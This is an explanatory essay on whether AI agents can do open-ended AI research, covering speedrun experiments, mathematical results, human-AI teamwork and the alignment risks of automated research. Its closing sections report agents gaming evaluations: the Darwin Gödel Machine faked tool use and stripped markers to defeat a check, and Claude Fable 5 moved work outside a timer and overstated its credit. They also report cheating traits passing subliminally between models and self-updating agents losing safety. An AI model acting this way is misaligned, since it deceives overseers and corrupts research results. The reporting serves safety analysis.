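The human experts thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But one expert, David Africa, noticed that as the agent discarded failed hypotheses, its new ones became narrower and less interesting. This is a serious weakness in a search for paradigms, where most early ideas fail and researchers have to decide whether to repair the approach or abandon it.

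Both agents used the same model, but the weaknesses don't seem to be specific to it. The team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. Sol used better data but again made no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed one of them toward its claim that no detector could exist.

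Blind review would remove some of these biases, and AI-written work has passed it. Intology reported in 2025 that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, which had some human help preparing the manuscript. But developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. NeurIPS has also twice had two committees review the same papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

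Better models or training may remove these weaknesses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the experiment will be repeated regularly to measure how quickly this happens. The change could be fast, since GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 performed so differently in the speedrun.

### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham of METR has proposed a simple model that explains much of this evidence. In it, improvements to a method are like apples on a tree, with shallow ideas on the low branches and deep ones higher up. Agents pick quickly and cheaply but can't reach very high, while people are slower but reach higher.

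Suppose a field has 100 possible discoveries and today's agents can make 60 of them. A few agents soon make all 60, and adding a thousand more would produce nothing new. People can still make the other 40, one at a time. When a company releases a better model, its agents make another 20 and then stop again. Each model therefore causes a jump in progress, followed by a slowdown. Progress across the whole industry can still look smooth because companies release models often. This example leaves out the possibility that a human discovery may open up new ones that agents can make.

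If this is right, comparing one agent with one person is misleading. An agent may do as much as a person in the first week, yet ten agents may achieve far less than ten people. The best plan would be to use agents until their returns fall below those of people, then spend the money on people. That would favor joint research for as long as there are discoveries only people can make.

The speedrun fits the model in some ways. Inventions became more common as contestants used up the easier ideas. METR (2026) has proposed the "expenditure horizon" as a summary measure of an agent's ability on optimization problems like this one. In the METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

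Fable 5's long run fits less well. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next week or so. Its progress slowed sharply but did not stop. It also returned to ideas that had failed and found that some now worked, as if new easy improvements had appeared while it was working. An agent that keeps finding shallow improvements this way might make a lot of progress without any deep ideas.

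### A few methods with large effects

The speedrun can't show whether shallow ideas matter as much in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied algorithmic innovations from 2012 to 2023 and traced most of the efficiency gains at large scale to a few whose benefit grows with the amount of compute. The main ones were the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

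To see why this matters, compare two made-up methods. One always makes training 3 times as efficient. The other makes a small run only twice as efficient, but its advantage grows in proportion to $C^{0.1}$, where $C$ is training compute. With ten million times as much compute, the second method's gain is

$$2 \times (10^7)^{0.1} \approx 10$$

A contest with small models would pick the first method, and a company training a very large model would want the second.

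In Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), none of the speedrun's ideas clearly belongs to the group whose benefits grow strongly with scale. The gains were slightly larger for small models, and the contest's founder expects that some ideas won't work at larger sizes. Muon works in large models, as its adoption shows, but its advantage doesn't necessarily grow with scale.

The 21-fold gain from shallow and moderate ideas is weak evidence that agents could produce most of the progress in advanced AI by refining existing methods. If the future resembles the past, a few methods will matter most at large scale, and an agent could repeatedly set records in a small contest without finding any of them.

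The historical evidence has limits too. Gundlach points out that the 2025 study selected innovations that had turned out to be important, which favors those that work well at scale. It also left out improvements in training data, where many small changes may add up to a large gain.

A large gain doesn't always require a deep idea. The transformer was a new design, but Chinchilla scaling came from systematic measurement. Researchers trained more than 400 models with different sizes and amounts of text, fitted curves to the results, and found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. This counts as tuning because every earlier method already let developers choose both quantities. Agents are already good at running many trials and analyzing the results, so they might have found this with enough compute.

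### What AI has done in mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI can do more than refine existing ideas comes from mathematics. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and believed that arrangements based on a square grid came close to the maximum. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

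A second result was about the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity from calculus called the Jacobian determinant can show whether such a function is reversible near a given point, meaning that the inputs can be recovered from the outputs. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a function of the same kind reverses the original one everywhere.

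With one variable, the conjecture holds because the determinant is the slope, and a graph with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line, which is always reversible. By July 2026, people working with Claude Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions, so the conjecture also fails in every higher dimension.

The new part was the function. Anyone with algebra software can calculate its Jacobian determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example. Something must therefore have guided the search toward a promising kind of function. People had supplied the conjecture and an exact test for a counterexample, and Tao then worked on explaining the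 example to other mathematicians.

The Navier–Stokes problem is a more complicated case. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether these equations for fluid flow allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds, or "blow up". On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). People wrote the official problem statement, which accepts a blow-up under such a force as a solution.

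People may also have supplied the method, but this is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed a human approach extremely quickly, whereas if OpenAI is right, they may also have found the approach.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, which Tao described that month in a post on the new results. The two mathematicians relied heavily on AI, and their theorem is stronger than the 10,000 agents' result, though they took longer to publish and had already been working on the problem. Supporters of joint research can reasonably cite this case, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

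### From solved problems to new paradigms

These results matter even though people posed the problems. Many good mathematicians had worked on the problems for decades with the known methods, so tuning those methods was probably not enough. Two of the results also contradicted the conjectures, and a system that could only extend accepted views would have had trouble finding them.

Some paradigm shifts in AI also began with a set problem whose answers could be checked. AlexNet won an existing competition. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translation, which already had standard datasets and automatic scoring. The transformer's inventors didn't need to foresee chatbots to find a method that chatbots would later depend on. An agent trying to raise a score might make a similar discovery, and people might recognize its importance only afterward.

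Search methods can also move from mathematics to AI research, at least when both problems have a numerical score. *Automatic research from mathematics to AI research* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that improved a 32-year-old bound on a Ramsey number, a quantity from the study of patterns in networks. Wang and colleagues then used the system in the NanoGPT speedrun, with only one or two small groups of chips.

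The main reason for doubt is that new methods in AI are much harder to check than proofs. A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct with little computation, so mistakes do little harm even when thousands of agents make them. A trial of a training method takes more computation, its result depends partly on luck, and the results of a small trial may not hold for a large model. The agents in the Epoch and Kirgis experiments did poorly under these conditions, even though the same generation of models was solving famous problems in mathematics.

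People could make AI research more like mathematics in this respect. They could ask agents for a method whose advantage grows with model size, rather than for the fastest way to train one small model, and test each candidate at several sizes. This would take a lot of compute, and the trend might still break at untested sizes. None of the experiments described here set agents this goal. If agents reached it, the claim that they only refine existing methods would be much harder to defend.

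Even then, people would have chosen what to look for. In some past paradigm shifts, that choice was a large part of the work. ImageNet's creators had to decide that computer vision needed a far larger collection of labeled photographs before anyone could compete to classify them. The researchers who developed RLHF had no automatic test for a helpful answer, so they built a reward model from people's preferences. The mathematical results are little evidence of whether AI agents can make such choices, since Erdős and others had already chosen the questions. In the Kirgis experiment, the agent that couldn't build a detector changed its question, but only to one it seemed able to answer with its failed experiments.

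## What human researchers add and when they slow the work

People take time to choose a question and judge the answer. Joint research finds a new paradigm sooner than autonomous AI only if people's choices and judgments improve the chance of success enough to make up for the delay.

### A simple test of the speed claim

As an illustration, suppose that a laboratory tries one research direction after another until one succeeds. Each direction takes time $t$ and succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before. On average the laboratory needs $1/p$ directions, so the expected time to a success is

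$$\frac{t}{p}$$

Joint research is then faster than autonomous research when

$$\frac{p_{\text{joint}}}{p_{\text{alone}}} > \frac{t_{\text{joint}}}{t_{\text{alone}}}$$

In words, people have to raise the chance of success by a larger factor than they raise the time.

Suppose agents working alone need 2 days for each direction and succeed 1% of the time, so their expected time to a success is 200 days. If people help choose the directions and discuss the results, each direction takes 6 days, but the chance of success rises to 5%. The expected time falls to 120 days, so the people speed up the work. But if those people are busy and the agents often wait for them, each direction might take 20 days. With the same 5% chance of success, the expected time is then 400 days, twice what the agents would need alone.

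These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $p$ for a paradigm shift. The test also assumes that the laboratory learns nothing from failures and that every attempt is a new idea. The second assumption can be badly wrong. In one of METR's long runs of the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, mostly by rearranging a few settings, and made training about 1% faster. Variants this similar give a laboratory far fewer than 650 chances of success.

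### When experiments are scarce

A company with many chips can try directions in parallel, so the number of chip-hours each trial uses matters as well as how long it takes. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chip-hours a day. Agents can propose as many directions as the chips can test, and 1% of their proposals work. People working with agents can consider only 5 directions a day, but 5% of those work.

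| | Agents alone | People and agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directions per day at 20 chip-hours each | 500 | 5 |
| Expected days to a success | 0.2 | 4 |
| Directions per day at 20,000 chip-hours each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected days to a success | 200 | 40 |

When trials take little compute, autonomous agents win easily, even though 99% of their ideas are bad. If trials take so much compute that agents and human-AI teams can each test only one direction every two days, whichever chooses better directions wins. The people then don't slow the work, because they can think about the next direction while the chips are busy.

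Cunningham and colleagues note that leading companies often use much of their compute for experiments, so these companies seem closer to the expensive case. The speedrun is closer to the cheap case. Two of its most productive contributors told METR that they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They had spent most of their time on unsuccessful ideas. One spent about 20 hours experimenting before a record-setting idea showed any promise, and about 20 more on ideas that failed around a different record. So cheap trials help agents only if they have enough different ideas to try.

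### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the total gain when only part of the work speeds up. If a share $h$ of the original work stays at human speed and AI does the rest $s$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}$$

Suppose a tenth of the work stays at human speed, so $h = 0.1$. If AI does the rest 10 times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. However fast the AI gets, the project can't go more than 10 times as fast, because a project that took 100 days still needs its 10 days of human work. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

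The law can be used to calculate how much better the human choices have to be. Suppose a project would take people 10 days of choosing and judging and 90 days of other work, and AI is 100 times as fast at all of it. The project takes 10.9 days if people still do the choosing and judging, and 1 day if AI does everything. To make up for the extra time, people have to make success about 11 times as likely.

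But if 40 of those 90 days are training runs that nobody can speed up, the project takes 50.5 days with people and 40.6 days without them. People then lengthen the project by only a quarter, and they make up for that if they raise its chance of success from 1% to 1.25%. People therefore lengthen a project by the largest proportion when everything else in it is fast.

The law assumes that the human share of the original work is fixed, but that share may shrink or grow. People can use AI to make their own decisions faster, or leave more of them to agents. But faster agents also produce more results for people to judge, as Anthropic found when human code review became a bottleneck.

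### What people contribute

The benchmark-building experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch* provides the clearest evidence on choosing and framing problems. After the agent stalled, the three instructions that helped were to give the test-taker a job lasting several hours, build each task from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by how the program behaved. Advice this short adds almost nothing to $t$, so it is worthwhile even if it raises $p$ only slightly.

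The experiment is less informative about advice given at the start, because the runs with detailed instructions also had sources a person had selected, and the team didn't test the two separately. AI judges found some serious faults without human help. In one case the agent had left the answers in files the test-taker could read. In another it cited a book chapter but had saved only the home page of a university's school of public health. Laboratories can therefore automate some of the judging, although the team says nobody yet knows how to delegate the decision about which problems are meaningful.

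In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) studied research taste. They took the main questions of three papers that a leading AI conference had selected for talks and gave each question, without the findings, to a group of six agents. The agents recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Other AI systems with the same amount of experiment time recovered at most about 21%.

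A researcher who worked on one of the papers, about planning in game-playing AI, then rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings. The researcher gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5, because they dealt with small details that would reveal little about the main question. So these agents could answer much of a good question but were poor at finding other good questions. This is one person's judgment of ideas on their own subject, and Du and Chung report no ratings of human proposals for comparison.

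Some of the agents' success came from an AI supervisor, which held them to their chosen directions, and from regular prompts to reconsider whether their work was important. Without these, the agents recovered 57.9% of the findings about planning instead of 75.8%. Human supervisors do much the same for their students, so this part of research may not always need people.

Experts can also notice mistakes that would ruin a result. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a theoretical computer scientist who asked Gemini 3 Pro to write up a theorem. The model planned the paper and expanded the proofs over eight rounds. Early on, the scientist saw that the model had left out relevant earlier work and made a false assumption in one step. Emami and colleagues think that without an expert the process would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. However, the scientist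 already knew the result, and people have less of this advantage when a discovery is also new to them.

### Comparing agents, people and teams

A good test of joint research would give the same problems to agents alone, people alone and both together. Recent studies tend to lack part of this design. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day contest with 17 data science problems, such as predicting which patients would return to a hospital. The 29 teams could use any AI tools. Luo and colleagues later gave the problems to three AI agents, which would have placed ninth, tenth and eleventh.

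Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone. The contest had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that the combination does better than people alone. The comparison with agents is also uneven, because the agents had ten minutes for each problem and the teams had ten days. The problems were designed to reward knowledge of particular industries, which favored people who had it. Even so, all three agents scored far above the median team, partly because teams got zero for any problem they skipped.

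*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) compares human-led and agent-run research on finding relevant telecom tickets. It concludes that combining the two is "likely the sweet spot" with current tools. But the agents started with data, code and tests that people had prepared, and the study acknowledges that the comparison wasn't controlled. METR has estimated how much progress money buys in the speedrun when it is spent on people or on agents, but not on people who use agents. It says an experiment on this would be very informative but difficult to organize.

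There is much more evidence about other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, as MIT Sloan reports, and found that on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This standard is demanding, because if a person scores 70 alone and an AI system scores 90, a combined score of 85 falls short even though the AI has helped the person a lot. It is still the right standard for the speed claim, because a laboratory could use the AI alone.

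According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), human-AI teams did better than either member alone when the people were better than the AI on their own. When the AI was better on its own, adding people usually made the results worse. A likely reason is that people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. Working as a team also tended to hurt performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. If research follows the same pattern, people may help more with inventing a method than with choosing among finished candidates, and they will begin to hinder the work at each step where AI becomes better than they are.

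These experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023, so none of them tested agents that can work on a research project for days. Taken alone, the studies from 2022 and 2023 were less discouraging, showing no overall effect in either direction. Today's AI can contribute more to a team, but the team must also outperform a stronger AI working alone. Emami and colleagues add that the rarity of successful teams may partly reflect a lack of good studies, because experiments with people are expensive and researchers have more incentive to work on autonomy.

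A person can also improve a team without being its best member, if people and AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups did best for this reason. Mixed research teams would gain less if people and AI made the same mistakes.

In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions with simulated human participants. They found that adding collaborators could lower performance if the team had no structure for coordinating its work. Performance improved when the team had a shared memory and a designated participant had to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams of three.

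Requiring constant approval can be harmful, though. When Emami and colleagues told an agent using GPT-5-mini to consult its user before every action, it asked 92 questions over ten research tasks, and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. The replies were automatic messages telling it to continue, so the interruptions gave it no advice. When the agent could decide whether to ask, it asked only once. People who wait for such an agent to ask may therefore miss chances to help.

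### What happened in chess

In chess, people were at first valuable partners to computers but later contributed little. Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, to combine human strategy with computer accuracy. Freestyle tournaments, which also allowed teams, followed in 2004. In the early tournaments, people with computers generally did better than computers alone.

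Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person, but human ideas still have some effect in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the champion Jon Edwards describes a new opening move as "human inspired and computer confirmed". Programs had missed the move's strength because it appeared to lose a piece in a shallow search.

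Such ideas now seem to decide very few games at the highest level. A commenter in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* unofficially counted 126 draws and no wins in the correspondence world championship that began in 2022. Draws alone don't prove that people contribute nothing, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play, so a good idea may not change the result.

AI research has no known limit of that kind, which is a reason to expect human ideas to stay valuable for longer. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, so programs could improve by playing enormous numbers of games. It would be harder for them to practice choosing a research problem. But a real advantage for human-computer teams can be temporary, as it was in chess.

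### Whether AI narrows the search

A search for new paradigms needs varied ideas as well as good ones. If ten agents propose the same direction, the laboratory has roughly one chance of success instead of ten. The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment mostly found the same ideas, so people with different training might widen the search. The evidence from other sciences, however, is that people who use AI explore a narrower range of topics.

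In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

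Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took samples of papers and measured the distance from the center of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. Scientists had used AI most on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. Working on these topics brings individual scientists more papers and citations, but it narrows the range of topics studied across science.

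The study by Hao and colleagues only weakly supports keeping people involved in AI research. People chose the topics and decided how to use the tools, so the study covers joint human-AI research and doesn't show what AI would have chosen alone. It suggests that human involvement doesn't guarantee variety. An autonomous agent might follow the available data even more closely, or its developers might direct it away from crowded areas. The study also left out computer science, relied mostly on papers that used older kinds of AI, and could not establish that AI caused the narrowing.

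In 2023, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who also co-authored the Hao study, proposed AI that looks where human researchers do not. Their model takes account of what different scientists know and predicts which discoveries they are likely to make. Users can then ask it for promising hypotheses that people would be unlikely to think of for a long time. Human and AI research can complement each other this way without people helping with the AI's projects, though the AI needs information about what people are working on so that it can do something else.

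### Human resistance to new paradigms

Human researchers can also delay a new paradigm. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* argues that scientists' incentives push them to optimize what they already know. Kuhn described a deeper resistance, in which scientists who have built their careers within a paradigm often refuse to give it up. He quoted Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. But Kuhn also thought this resistance was useful because it stops a field from abandoning a productive framework at every odd result and makes scientists study a serious anomaly until they know exactly where the framework fails.

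Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested Planck's remark in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying research areas in the life sciences after the early deaths of 452 eminent scientists. The scientists' collaborators then published less in those areas, while outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Leading scientists may therefore discourage newcomers even without trying to.

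The study doesn't show that these newcomers created new paradigms. AI research also differs from the life sciences because a company can adopt a better training method without persuading the rest of the field. Inside the company, though, a few senior researchers may decide which ideas get experiment compute. Rejecting strange proposals can make an ordinary improvement more likely, but it can also rule out the rare idea that would have changed the field. An AI agent has no career to protect and could pursue such an idea for months.

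AI systems may keep human researchers' habits even when no people are involved, because they learn from what people have written. Emami and colleagues report the concern that language models overrepresent some paradigms and underrepresent new ideas. Developers may also train agents to share human taste. The prompts in Du and Chung's experiment often included instructions to consider how a human researcher would see the agents' work.

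This makes the low ratings in that experiment harder to interpret, since experts can dislike an idea because it is unfamiliar. But the author who rated the proposals complained that they focused too much on minor details, and an expert would be unlikely to say that about an idea that threatens a paradigm.

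## How automated research could raise alignment risk

People slow research down, but the delays give them time to notice when a system is going wrong. If AI systems take over the work, capabilities could advance faster than people can test them, and a flaw in one system could spread to its successors. Automated research could also optimize for a faulty measure of success, and fewer people might understand the work well enough to step in.

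### Capabilities could outrun safety testing

As AI systems get better at research, they can shorten the time between generations of models, but safety work doesn't necessarily speed up too. People still have to measure what a new model can do, work out which abilities are dangerous, and build and test safeguards. If they fall behind, a company may deploy a model, perhaps to design its successor, before anyone knows how it will behave. AISI warns of this in its November primer and adds that faster research could bring forward abilities that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. People would then need safeguards sooner.

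Suppose a full safety test takes three months and begins as soon as a model is ready. As the interval between generations shrinks, less of what the company is using has been fully tested.

| Months between generations | Share of the time that the newest model is still under test | Newer models that exist when the test ends |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 100% | 3 |

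If a company builds a new generation of its model every month and testing takes three months, the testers report on a model that is three generations old. If they find a serious fault, the company may already have used the faulty model to build the later generations.

Short intervals between generations are dangerous when a month brings as much change as a year used to, as the example assumes. If a company merely divides one yearly release into twelve small ones, most of what testers learned about last month's model will still be true of this month's.

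Testing could get faster too, because AI can do some of it. Suppose a test takes three months, and AI does two months of that work ten times as fast, while the remaining month goes to outside experts and to watching how people use the model. The test then takes 1.2 months, which is fast enough if a new generation arrives every three months but too slow if one arrives every month.

A company can also wait for the test results before it starts on the next model, which slows it down but prevents a gap from opening. The danger of speed therefore depends partly on competition. Pachocki believes OpenAI must pursue RSI to stay at the frontier, which suggests that waiting would be hard.

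Safeguards may already lag behind AI capabilities. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes the gap as "growing fast" for both misuse and loss of control. It is less clear whether automation will widen it much further. AISI also sees reasons why progress could slow, and *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree about how far the automation of AI research could go.

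### Flaws could pass from one generation to the next

AISI points out that the more of the research AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. An AI system may write practice problems for its successor, choose the training data and grade the answers. If it grades confident answers higher than they deserve, training will make the successor sound more confident. The successor may then pass on the same fault when it grades the next model's answers.

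Even a small risk at each step can add up. Suppose that each generation has a 98% chance of preserving the goals that people intended, that success in one generation has no bearing on the next, and that nobody ever repairs a failure. The chance that the intended goals survive twenty generations is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

or about 67%. With a 99.9% chance per generation, it would be about 98%.

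These percentages are invented, and the assumption of independence may be wrong in either direction. If the company's training method had a 2% chance of a basic flaw that would show up at the first step, and otherwise always worked, the chance of success would be 98% after both one generation and twenty. But more capable systems may be harder to align. If each generation's chance of success were one percentage point lower than the last, starting at 98%, the intended goals would survive all twenty generations only about 8% of the time.

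The assumption that nobody repairs a failure matters just as much. Let $p_k$ be the chance that generation $k$ has the intended goals, and let $q$ be the chance that people or their tools find and repair an existing failure before the next generation. Then

$$p_{k+1} = 0.98\,p_k + q\,(1-p_k)$$

The chance that the twentieth generation has the intended goals rises from 67% to about 85% if $q$ is 10%, and to about 96% if $q$ is 50%. So even imperfect correction makes a large difference, provided that the failure does no irreparable harm first and the system doesn't resist the repair.

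### Traits that pass through unrelated data

People could not find every inherited flaw by reading the training data. In a 2025 experiment on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers picked up the preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

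In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more worrying traits can spread this way. They used a chess task that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They altered the teacher's internal activity so that it tried to cheat in every game, then had it produce 100,000 sequences of numbers. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of teachers altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

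A trait that appears only under certain conditions can spread too. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the prompts with a man's name. A safety test could miss such a fault if it never included the condition that triggers it.

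There are good reasons to doubt that subliminal learning would carry a flaw through many generations. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and learning a limited set of changes to add to them. The effect was strongest when that set was of medium size, and it disappeared when training could adjust all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one case, a student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the standard introduction used in training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

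Dubiński and colleagues' later results don't answer this objection, because they also trained their students with LoRA. In the chess experiment, the students also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words or digits, which contain more information than the numbers alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A company that repeatedly updates one model would therefore run a greater risk than one that trains each generation from scratch.

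Inspecting a model may also reveal inherited traits that reading its training data would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the changes to the student's parameters, without looking at the training data. However, the traits in these experiments are much simpler than a hidden goal. Faults can also be inherited without a hidden signal, for example when an AI researcher gives good grades to wrong answers.

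AI could also help fix alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports success with failures that benchmarks already measure, but it also cites a warning that people could miss an automated researcher's errors on tasks they find hard to judge.

### Agents that become less safe as they improve

Agents that update themselves provide more direct evidence that safety can decline over time. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that wrote their own programming problems and trained on the solutions. Over 200 training steps, the models gave fewer and fewer safe responses to harmful requests, even though their practice material contained nothing openly harmful. This decline resembles the example in which each step has a small chance of failure.

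Safety declined differently when an agent learned from its memory instead of changing its parameters. A customer service agent remained stable for dozens of simulated conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and its safety test score fell sharply. A constant failure rate per generation would describe this decline poorly, because a single event caused most of it.

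A programming agent in the same study kept notes on strategies that had worked on ordinary tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any notes, and 54.4% after three rounds of note-taking. When the team told it to treat the notes as references and make its own decisions, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%. In one of the self-trained models, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. These were quick fixes, and a company would probably try harder. But the results suggest that even an obvious fault can be hard to repair fully, so $q$ could be low.

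An agent may behave differently on each attempt, so comparing it before and after an update can't always show that the update caused a particular failure. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each self-updating personal assistant with one that could not update itself. In one example of the failures it tested for, an assistant turns feedback on one task into a general rule, then later follows the rule and reveals access information that nobody needs, while the paired assistant keeps the information private. The self-updating agents completed more tasks in all but one of the comparisons, so the updates that caused safety failures were often useful.

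Das and colleagues searched for such failures by choosing safety tests that the fixed assistant passed, then revising the tasks to find cases where the self-updating assistant failed. Their results show that useful updates can cause harm, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use. They also found that a monitor reading the agents' written reasoning could prevent unsafe behavior with few false alarms.

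None of these agents was building a new AI model, and most of the failures did not indicate a hidden goal. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests is doing what its user wants, which is closer to misuse than to misalignment. The experiments are still relevant to AI research because they show that safety training can wear off while an agent learns something else, and an automated loop that measured only capability would record the result as an improvement.

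### A loop that optimizes the wrong thing

Every automated research loop needs a way to decide which changes to keep. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call this the evaluator and consider it the main limit on self-improvement. They rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. Reported gains from self-improvement tend to be larger where the evaluator is stronger.

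If people can fool an evaluator, an automated search can too. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes to a training program, of which 10 make it better and 10 only exploit a weakness in the test. If the agents keep every change that raises the score, they will adopt all 20, and half of the apparent improvements will be false. Later changes will build on these false improvements, and the false share may grow as real improvements become harder to find.

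The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, sometimes wrote that it had used a software tool when it had not. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to stop this. The researchers added special markers to the record of every real tool use, so any markers in the agent's own text showed that it had made up the event. One version of the agent replaced the markers with a different format. It scored highly because the check for false claims had no markers to find, but it had not solved the problem. Such cheating was more common when the agent could see the code for the check.

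Claude Fable 5 mixed real research with similar tricks in the CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable had the useful idea of starting with smaller images, which take less computation to process. After people removed the tricks, its best program took 1.83 seconds, 7.6% less than the 1.98 seconds of the best known program. The automatic timer had shown a 22% improvement before the tricks were removed.

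Some of the tricks moved work outside the timed part of the program. Others had nothing to do with the program, such as submitting near-identical copies in the hope of getting a faster machine. Fable also left the chip idle for 60 untimed seconds so that it would cool down and run slightly faster. In its notes, Fable distinguished some of these tricks from "genuine" speedups. It often used the tricks after it had declared its work complete and the software had prompted it to keep improving, when a loop has the fewest real improvements left to find.

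An agent can also mislead people about its results, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did in Epoch AI's tests. In one run of the CIFAR contest, Fable claimed credit for techniques already in its starting program. A person auditing one project can correct such claims, but the errors become much harder to remove if other agents accept the reports without checking them and plan new experiments around them.

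In July 2026, Weco's AIDE² spent eight days rewriting its own research agent and outperformed a version that experts had tuned for two years, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). An outer loop rewrites the agent and selects improvements under fixed evaluation budgets, according to AI Engineer's company profile. A fixed budget stops a version from winning because it had more resources, but only tasks that had no part in the selection can show whether the winner became better at research or better at satisfying the tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this kind of check to thousands of attempts to make programs more efficient. The agents improve a measure of success that is easy to compute, and the experimenters evaluate the same code on realistic, held-back tasks.

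Reward hacking might be self-limiting, because a self-improvement loop that adopts false improvements will stop producing better systems. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the view that self-improvement could halt after the first round if an AI can't tell whether its own work is good. Some systems also detect the problem. A-Evolve-Training, for example, began treating its internal score as unreliable when its external score stopped rising.

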